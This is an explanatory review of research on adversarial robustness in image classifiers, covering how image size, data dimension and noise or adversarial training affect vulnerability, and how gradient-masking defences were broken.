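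Having barely more images than dimensions also makes the box too small in its narrowest directions. Even for independent Gaussian samples, this would add about 0.4 to the exponent at 96 by 96, but only 0.03 at 32 by 32. The altered copies are far from independent, so the effect could be larger. Part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 may therefore come from the method, and I would not rely on the exact rate at which λ grows.

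The conclusion about the cube theorem is much safer. The theorem can guarantee something at a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ only if λ is below 0.001, which is hundreds of times smaller than the lowest estimate, and no plausible correction for the altered copies is that large.

This removes one argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable, but it doesn't prove that they are avoidable. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires separation between the classes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to check for real images. In their own attacks, larger pictures still needed smaller changes per pixel, which the cube theorem can't explain.

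## Do larger images make classifiers easier to attack in practice?

Fooling a classifier usually takes a smaller change per pixel when images are larger, but the total ℓ2 length of that change usually grows. The best evidence comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who in June 2026 reported attacks on 192 networks at four image sizes.

Earlier tests were small in scale. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) resized small greyscale images and attacked networks using perturbations within fixed ℓ∞ limits. Without a defence, the networks for 14 by 14 images were nearly always more robust than those for 56 by 56. When compression was used to clean the images first, the networks for larger images were more robust at the smaller limits.

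### 192 networks at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so n rises from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject stays the same. The larger versions contain real extra detail, unlike digits enlarged by copying pixels. They used the same collections as in their localisation estimates: 4,500 photographs of seeds, 15,000 photographs of food and 17,411 AI-generated images. For the AI images, the task is to name the generator.

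The experiments used four architectures. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth is a small trainable classifier on top of the image encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. Each architecture was trained normally, trained adversarially, or combined with one of two defences that clean the input before classification, using either JPEG compression or a denoising network.

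The attack was PGD with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. The reported result for each network is the mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives this error for the most robust network at each image size, along with the equivalent ℓ2 length, √(n × error).

| | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
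|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds: mean squared error, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Seeds: ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food: mean squared error, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| Food: ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| AI images: mean squared error, in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| AI images: ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the error needed for an attack fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 23-fold for AI images. For seeds, the typical change to one value fell from 6.6 steps on the 0–255 scale to 1.7. On food and AI images, the error needed was smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 32 combinations of architecture and defence, not just the most robust ones.

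### A smaller change per pixel, but a longer attack

When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the input dimension n grows 39-fold. If the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error stayed the same, the mean squared error would fall 39-fold. If the larger images were enlarged copies of the smaller ones, the best achievable error would stay the same and the ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold. The most robust networks fell between these two cases, with ℓ2 distances growing 1.6-fold for seeds, 2.65-fold for food and 1.3-fold for AI images.

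For seeds and food, the ℓ2 length was greater at 400 pixels than at 64 in all 32 combinations of architecture and defence. For AI images, it fell in seven of the 16, all of them with MobileNet or ResNet-50. With the adversarially trained MobileNet, for example, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size matters more when a task depends on weak cues, such as the traces a generator leaves in its images.

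Their claim that adversarial examples get easier to make as n grows is therefore right if the size of the change is measured by mean squared error, but mostly wrong if it is measured by ℓ2 length. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit would usually do worse on the larger images, while one who can change every pixel by a fixed amount would do better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found the latter with much smaller attacks.

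Even the loss of robustness per pixel isn't an inevitable result of larger pictures. A classifier could first average a 400-pixel picture down to 64 pixels, which shrinks the length of any perturbation at least 6.25-fold. If the averaged pictures resembled those the small network was trained on, fooling it on 90% of seeds would take a length of about 17.9, whereas 4.6 was enough for the best network trained on the large seed pictures. The networks for small pictures were typically less accurate on clean ones, but the comparison shows that much more robustness is possible at 400 pixels than these networks achieved.

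### What else changed with the size?

For seeds, the most robust network was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes, both with adversarial training. If ResNet-50 is used at every size, the error falls only 5.6-fold instead of 15-fold, and the ℓ2 length grows 2.64-fold, from 1.7 to 4.6. That growth is almost the same as for food, where ResNet-50 was the most robust at all four sizes. The dip in the seeds' ℓ2 length at 128 pixels therefore comes from the change of network.

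The settings for adversarial training may also have contributed. At every image size, the training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, the networks never trained on a change longer than 2. A change of that length has a mean squared error of 0.00033 at 64 pixels but only 0.000008 at 400, so the defence would have been much weaker per pixel on large images. This can't explain the whole trend, because the error also fell 8-fold for ResNet-50 on food with ordinary training.

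CLIP's encoder always receives a 224 by 224 picture, or 150,528 values, because the system enlarges the two smaller sizes and shrinks the two larger ones. On food, the error needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier still fell 6.5-fold as the images got larger. The cause can't be the number of values the encoder processes, but it could be the amount of detail in the picture or the effect of resizing on the perturbation.

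A cleaner test keeps the network and the picture the same and varies only what the attacker can change. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) ran this test on systems that detect pictures from unfamiliar classes. A vision transformer received CIFAR pictures enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 or 384 pixels a side. The pictures were harder to attack when the attacker had to change the small version before enlargement than when the attacker could change the enlarged version directly. An attacker who works on the enlarged version can also add patterns too fine for the small picture to contain.

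### Can better accuracy make up for it?

The 90% figures leave out pictures that a network gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy counts those pictures as failures, so it can rise with picture size if the extra detail improves clean accuracy enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that for very small perturbations, networks for larger pictures may still be more accurate overall.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that modestly increasing the size of test images improved robustness. They trained networks to resist ℓ∞ attacks on 224 by 224 photographs, then tested them at other sizes without retraining. Every network tested this way had its highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels per side. The table gives the results for the most robust one, a large convolutional network of the ConvNeXt family.

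| Pixels a side | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Correct pictures that the attack fools at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 26% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 25% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 26% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27% | 27.9% |

Increasing the image size from 224 to 288 pixels per side raises the input dimension n by 65%, but at 4/255 the attack fools about the same share of correctly classified images. Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy. At 8/255 the advantage of larger images disappears by 288 pixels, so the benefit depends on the strength of the attack.

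This range of sizes is much narrower than in the 2026 experiments, and the networks' weights stayed the same throughout. The result is good evidence that a larger n doesn't always lower robust accuracy, but we can infer little from it about networks trained from scratch on much larger images.

### Attacks that aim for a chosen label

So far, an attack has counted as a success if it produced any wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular label has a smaller region to reach, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues asked how much farther away that region is. Their extension of the cube theorem bounds this extra distance and has a short proof. V is now the smallest share of the cube that any label covers, and U is still the highest density of the original class.

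1. Expand the target label's region by ε₀ = √(ln(1/V)/π). Because of concentration in the cube, the expanded region covers about half of the cube or more.
2. Expand it by a further ε. It now covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²).
3. The original class has density at most U, so at most a share U·exp(−πε²) of its pictures are farther than ε₀ + ε from the target label.

For a fixed mean squared error γ, ε is √(nγ), so the constant extra length ε₀ becomes negligible by comparison in large pictures. The targeted attack then needs an error of about

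γ · (1 + √(ln(1/V)/(πnγ)))²

which approaches γ as n grows.

Apart from U, the weak point is the assumption that V doesn't shrink with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier has to assign each class a sizeable share of the cube. But their own estimates of localisation imply that photographs fill almost none of it, so a classifier could label every photograph correctly and still assign nearly all of the cube to one class.

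The experiments used targeted attacks on the most robust network for each image collection and size, with each label as the target in turn. The table compares the results, averaged over the target labels, with those of attacks that accept any wrong label.

| | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds: ratio of mean squared errors | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Seeds: extra ℓ2 length | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
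| Food: ratio of mean squared errors | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Food: extra ℓ2 length | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| AI images: ratio of mean squared errors | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| AI images: extra ℓ2 length | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The ratio falls with size for seeds and food, as the theorem predicts, but not for AI images. The extra ℓ2 length fits the theorem less well. If all the labels covered equal shares of the cube, the theorem would allow an extra length of about 1 at every size, but for food the extra length grows from 1.7 to 3.2. The theorem therefore doesn't explain these results, which isn't surprising given how large U is for photographs.

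The practical finding doesn't depend on the theorem. Attacks that aim for a chosen label need perturbations 1.5 to 2 times as long on average as attacks that accept any wrong label, and at most about 2.5 times as long for the hardest label. Attacks could reach every target label from every true class.

### The dimension of the data

Intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data, could also matter. For photographs, it is far smaller than the input dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, compared with 150,528 input values.

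*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) attributes networks' vulnerability to the gap between the input dimension, n, and the number of directions in which the data vary. In its model, the data form clusters that each vary in only a few directions, and each cluster has a small random offset in all n dimensions. The network learns these offsets in training because every example in a cluster shares the same one. An attacker can then use them to change the network's answer without altering the meaningful part of the input.

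For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that the attack needed gets smaller as the gap widens, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They conclude that needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable. The ℓ2 attacks on seeds and food grew with image size, but they shrank relative to the length of the picture. This is consistent with the proof, because its model keeps the distances between clusters about the same as n grows, whereas the distances between real pictures grow roughly as √n.

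### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that neither of these dimensions is the critical one. They measure the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. "Class region" is a plainer name. They sample it like this:

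1. Start from random static, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Stop when the confidence passes 90%, and keep the result.

They estimate the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the samples along their principal directions:

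(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The participation ratio equals d if the samples vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become closer to equal as the dimension rises. This estimate is too low when there are too few samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The table gives participation ratios.

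| Network | n | Class region | Natural pictures of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, with 32 by 32 input | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, with 224 by 224 input | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

By the neighbour method, the Wide ResNet's regions have a dimension of at least 500, while natural CIFAR-10 pictures have a dimension of about 20. The samples from these networks look like static to people. For CLIP, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

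### Does a high dimension put the region close by?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the input space that every picture is close to it. To show how this could work, they replace the region with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point of the cube. Take another random point. Along any one coordinate, the squared difference between this point and the centre averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − d directions, which contribute (n − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance is about

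(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

For n = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 at low d to about 50 when d equals n. (The formula itself gives 11 at full dimension. It treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores the short axes.)

The calculation is less helpful for explaining adversarial examples than it looks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, about four times the Euclidean length of the largest change that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The region's size also matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 spans all 3,072 dimensions, but a random point is typically 21.6 away from it, almost as far as from a single point.

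### What the correlation leaves open

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, and the most robust had a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. As robust accuracy increased, the squared distance from random static to the class region rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural pictures were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. At least seven ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend in a separate test with nine classes.

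All 18 networks have the same input dimension n, so n can't explain why their robust accuracy ranges from zero to over 70%. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples from these regions were recognisable animals.

None of the networks were trained specifically to reduce this dimension, so the comparison can't show that a lower dimension causes robustness; adversarial training might produce both. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% although the participation ratios of its regions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust even when some of its regions have ratios close to the maximum.

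The sampling method could also produce much of the correlation by itself. Uniform static has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify static as a cat, the resulting samples are still almost pure static, and their participation ratio stays near that value. If the sampling had started from photographs of dogs, equally tiny changes would have left the ratio near 10, even for the same network and the same region. A high value therefore partly reflects how close the region is to the starting points.

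The 90% threshold is also a problem because it is much stricter for robust networks. They are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Rescaling a network's confidence could also change the measured region without changing any of its labels or its robust accuracy.

Natural photographs are only some of the pictures that people would recognise. Suppose the pictures in a class have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per value. Adding Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2 raises the ratio to about 27, and noise at σ = 0.4 raises it to about 122. People can still recognise ordinary photographs with noise at σ = 0.4, though perhaps not tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap between people and the most robust networks may therefore be much smaller than the gap between 10 and 250.

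*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, found a correlation in the opposite direction for errors in noise. The researchers searched random flat slices of the input space for points that a network confidently assigned to a chosen class. The fewer dimensions a slice needed to contain such a point, the higher they took the dimension of the class's high-confidence region to be. Across many CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05, at least for the two classes they tested.

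The two results are compatible because they use different measures and different networks. But if robustness to noise and robustness to attacks rise together, a single measure of dimension can't easily explain both, since it would have to rise for one and fall for the other. A direct test would apply both measures to the same networks, then train a network to lower the dimension of its class regions and see whether its errors move farther from the inputs.

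## Does training on noise protect against attacks, and the reverse?

If Ford and colleagues are right, training on noise should help against attacks, and adversarial training should help with noise. They tested both predictions in 2019, and later benchmarks have repeated the comparison on many more networks.

### The 2019 results

Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. They left out Gaussian noise, which some networks had been trained on, and averaged accuracy over the other 15 corruptions at five strengths each. The table gives these averages and some of the individual results, in per cent.

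| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Noise training and adversarial training both raised mean accuracy by about five points, but the whole gain from noise training came from the three noise corruptions. Over the other 12 corruptions, the ordinary network averaged 80.7%, the noise-trained one 79.4% and the adversarially trained one 81.8%. Noise training lowered accuracy on four of the five kinds of blur. With σ up to 0.4, it lowered the overall mean to 74.7%.

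Accuracy fell most with fog and contrast changes. At the strongest contrast setting, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures to about 87%, compared with 95% for the ordinary network. That explains the drop from 94.7% to 86.7% at the mildest contrast setting, but only part of the much larger drop at the strongest.

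A network trained on noisy ImageNet pictures learned to handle one very specific kind of noise. The training raised accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. But when Ford and colleagues tested on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy pictures as JPEGs, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the strongest noise setting, JPEG compression alone cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference.

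Noise training also improved robust accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did, in line with the distances Ford and colleagues had measured.

### Why does fog get harder?

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the pattern by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Natural pictures are mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise has equal strength at every frequency, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a natural picture. Fog and changes in contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

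Yin and colleagues propose that noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. They tested this in several ways:

- They added one wave pattern at a time, always with an ℓ2 length of 4, to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.
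- They filtered random noise to keep only some of its frequencies and scaled it to a length of 8. When only the lowest frequencies remained, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. With high-frequency noise, it made far more.
- They trained a network behind a filter that removed fine detail from every picture. It did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, much like the networks trained on noise or attacks.

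This trade-off can occur even in a linear classifier. Suppose its inputs are one low-frequency value and one high-frequency value, both +1 for one class and −1 for the other. With weights of 1 and 3, the nearest error is 1.26 away, but a change to the low-frequency value alone must be 4 to cause an error. With equal weights, the nearest error is 1.41 away, so the classifier is more robust to attacks and Gaussian noise, but a low-frequency change of 2 is now enough to cause an error. The half-space formula doesn't cover fog, because it links attacks to noise that is equally strong in all directions, and fog moves a picture a long way in only a few directions.

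Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest setting and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this drop to the noise destroying the normal statistics of natural pictures. Fog has a definite structure that the random noise lacks.

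More varied training avoids much of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a set of image transformations chosen to improve clean accuracy, helped on nearly every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The 2019 scores are now far out of date. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, 2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by adding synthetic images and images with altered artistic styles to the training data.

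### Near-perfect accuracy in weak noise, and none under attack

Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench*, revised in 2026, compares 13 training methods on 229 networks. It estimates noise accuracy from 100 random changes per picture, where the radius is the most any one value can change. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise training and PGD training both used a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Training on uniform noise gave 99.1% noise accuracy at that radius but 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training gave 99.6% noise accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy.

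Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves noise accuracy "for free", while noise training does almost nothing against attacks. At first sight, 99.1% and 0% also seem to contradict any close link between the two kinds of error. But the noise here is very weak, and the half-space formula predicts this result:

1. Uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per value. Added up over thousands of values, it acts much like Gaussian noise with σ = 0.018.
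2. If the network is right on 99% of the noisy copies of a picture, the formula puts the nearest error at 2.33 × 0.018, or 0.042.
3. An attack that can change every value by 8/255 can move the picture by up to 1.74, about 40 times as far.

For a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, the nearest error would have to be about 1.4 away to be out of reach of this attack. The noise error rate would then be less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Testing on 100 noisy copies would not distinguish that classifier from one with an error 0.05 away, since both will usually get all 100 right. Even the ordinary network in the benchmark has a noise accuracy of 97.6%, and its robust accuracy is also 0%.

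The formula applies to each picture separately, so an average over pictures doesn't give a typical distance. Of the pictures the noise-trained network classified correctly, 94.9% had a noise accuracy of at least 99%, which is better than the average. But to withstand the attack, a picture's error rate in noise would have to be far below what can be measured by counting errors.

Training on stronger noise should push errors farther away, as it did for Ford and colleagues, but the benefit is limited. At σ = 0.1, a picture 0.5 away from a flat boundary produces about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies. Training therefore almost never includes an error to correct, even though the boundary is still well within an attacker's reach. PGD training avoids this problem because the attack searches for the remaining errors. Networks also overfit to noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues' network, trained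 and tested at σ = 0.15, correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

One method in the benchmark trains the model on the worst of 20 noisy copies of each input. Robey and colleagues proposed it as a compromise between average and worst-case training. It reached 33% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under AutoAttack.

### Which pictures count?

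Zhang and colleagues compute noise accuracy only on pictures that the network gets right without noise, but they compute robust accuracy on all the test pictures. They reasonably argue that a network can't be robust on a picture it already gets wrong. However, the published noise accuracies therefore leave out the main drawback of PGD training, a drop in clean accuracy from 94.9% to 83.8%.

The table shows the estimated percentage of all test pictures that each network gets right when uniform noise is added. Each figure is the network's noise accuracy multiplied by its clean accuracy, which slightly understates the true percentage because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. AT-PR is a variant of adversarial training that looks for the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

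| Training | Clean | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

At radius 0.03, the correction reverses the ranking, with uniform noise training at about 93% and PGD training at about 84%. PGD training does worse than ordinary training here because noise this weak causes few errors, so the loss of clean accuracy matters more. At radius 0.12, PGD training does much better than uniform noise training and about as well as Gaussian noise training.

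The claim that adversarial training automatically makes a network accurate in noise is too strong. Adversarial training makes a network's correct answers more stable in noise, which helps once the noise is strong enough. Noise training is better for someone who expects only weak random noise. It is also much faster, taking 3 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for AT-PR.

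### Gaining accuracy in noise by giving up robustness

Researchers have also tried to adapt adversarial training to improve noise accuracy directly. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on noise accuracy, which has a simple explanation. When a network makes an error, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If L is the average loss over the noisy copies of a picture, the noise error rate must therefore satisfy

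μ ≤ L/ln 2

Lowering L directly would be ordinary noise training. The method they actually use is closer to adversarial training:

1. Start from random static.
2. For 100 steps, add a little noise and then move the picture so as to raise the network's loss and reduce the squared ℓ2 distance to the original.
3. Train on the results, but give each one a weight proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so that the most extreme examples count less.

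The table compares this method with PGD training. All figures are percentages. The noise accuracies are well above clean accuracy, so they again seem to leave out pictures that the network gets wrong without noise. This hardly affects the comparison, because the two methods have almost the same clean accuracy.

| Network and training | Clean | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 | PGD attack, 8/255 |
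|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | 82.0 | 95.3 | 77.0 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, new method | 82.4 | 95.5 | 80.6 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, PGD | 49.6 | 92.1 | 59.0 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, new method | 50.0 | 92.3 | 67.1 | 17.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the new method gains 3.6 points of accuracy in the strongest noise and loses 13 under attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say their theory predicts this, because the weights stop the network from concentrating on the worst cases. That explanation is unconvincing because the weights are so mild that even an example with a loss of 10 has its weight reduced by only 1%. Removing the weights lowered a Wide ResNet's noise accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 64.0%, but made no difference to a ResNet-18 on the same data. Without repeated training runs, chance could explain the three-point drop.

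The difference in norms is a more likely reason for the trade-off. The new method trains on changes that are small in ℓ2, but the test attack is limited in ℓ∞. Even among linear classifiers with the same error rate in Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest error can differ by a factor of up to √n. A network could therefore make fewer errors in noise and have a greater ℓ2 distance to the nearest error, yet become easier to attack in ℓ∞. A test with ℓ2 attacks would help settle this, but *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* doesn't report one. It also doesn't compare the method with plain noise training, which needs far less computation. The new method takes about 7 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, or nearly 12 hours for the full 100 passes.

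### Does corruption accuracy fall without robust accuracy?

Another kind of experiment changes the network's structure instead of its training data. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features can't all be perpendicular in such networks, so changing one feature partly changes others, and an attacker can exploit this. In a small artificial task with one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions for eight classes, accuracy under attack was 11%.

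They then put a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent as they narrowed the bottleneck. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
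| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |

Accuracy on corrupted inputs fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack was low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability to attacks isn't just a result of the network's reduced capacity.

Corruption accuracy was between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width, so nearly all of its fall came from mistakes on clean pictures rather than from a loss of robustness to corruption. Robust accuracy was 15% of clean accuracy at the widest setting and 20% at the narrowest. Neither kind of robustness got worse relative to clean accuracy, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether one can change without the other. Like the benchmark figures, it shows how easily a change in clean accuracy can be mistaken for a change in robustness.

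### Where the protection carries over

Adversarial training most clearly fails to help in noise on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network can withstand many attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3. But Ford and colleagues found that it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

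The cause is that the network applies a threshold to each pixel, which erases any change too small to cross it. This shortcut works for digits but not for photographs. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 moves about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, and many of them cross the threshold. Thresholding also makes the network very far from linear, so the half-space formula gives no reason to expect protection against small changes to carry over to noise.

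*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness to one natural corruption also mostly failed to transfer to others. Some robustness did transfer among corruptions that add noise or change the brightness, most of all between Gaussian noise and impulse noise.

For photographs, adversarial training protects against noise better than noise training protects against attacks. Adversarial training helps with strong random noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and some kinds of blur, but in weak noise the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the benefit. Noise training moves the nearest errors farther from the picture, but usually not far enough to stop an attack at the standard ℓ∞ limit. The exception so far is Kindermans and Staats' task with computer-drawn curves, where noise training stopped most attacks within a small ℓ2 limit. Neither method helps with fog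 or low contrast, and both usually lower accuracy on such images.

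## Can accuracy in noise serve as a check on an adversarial defence?

Accuracy in noise can show that a defence is bad, but not that it works, because a network can be accurate in noise and still fail under every attack. If a defended network makes as many mistakes in Gaussian noise as the undefended one, the defence probably hasn't moved the nearest errors any farther away.

### How a defence can hide its errors

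PGD uses the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. A defence can make that gradient useless without removing any nearby errors, which is called gradient masking. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. A slightly larger change still moves pixels to the next level, and the network that receives the rounded image is as easy to fool as before.

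Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the attack limits that each defence's own paper had set. They used a different method for each kind of masking:

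- Some defences, such as rounding and JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real defence on the picture, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the picture unchanged. This works because the defence's output closely resembles its input.
- Other defences change the picture at random each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker searches over other variables, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

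One of the random defences resizes and pads each picture before classifying it. Its inventors' strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack that covered many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to zero by using averaged gradients.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots. The networks were so confident that computer arithmetic rounded their gradients to zero, and a modified loss function solved the problem.

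### The test that Ford and colleagues proposed

Ford and colleagues ran noisy ImageNet photographs through six published defences that attackers had already broken. The defences were bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, random resizing with padding, pixel deflection (which replaces random pixels with nearby ones), total variance minimisation (which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly) and guided denoising (which trains a network to clean the picture). None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that the inventors could have discovered the masking with this test.

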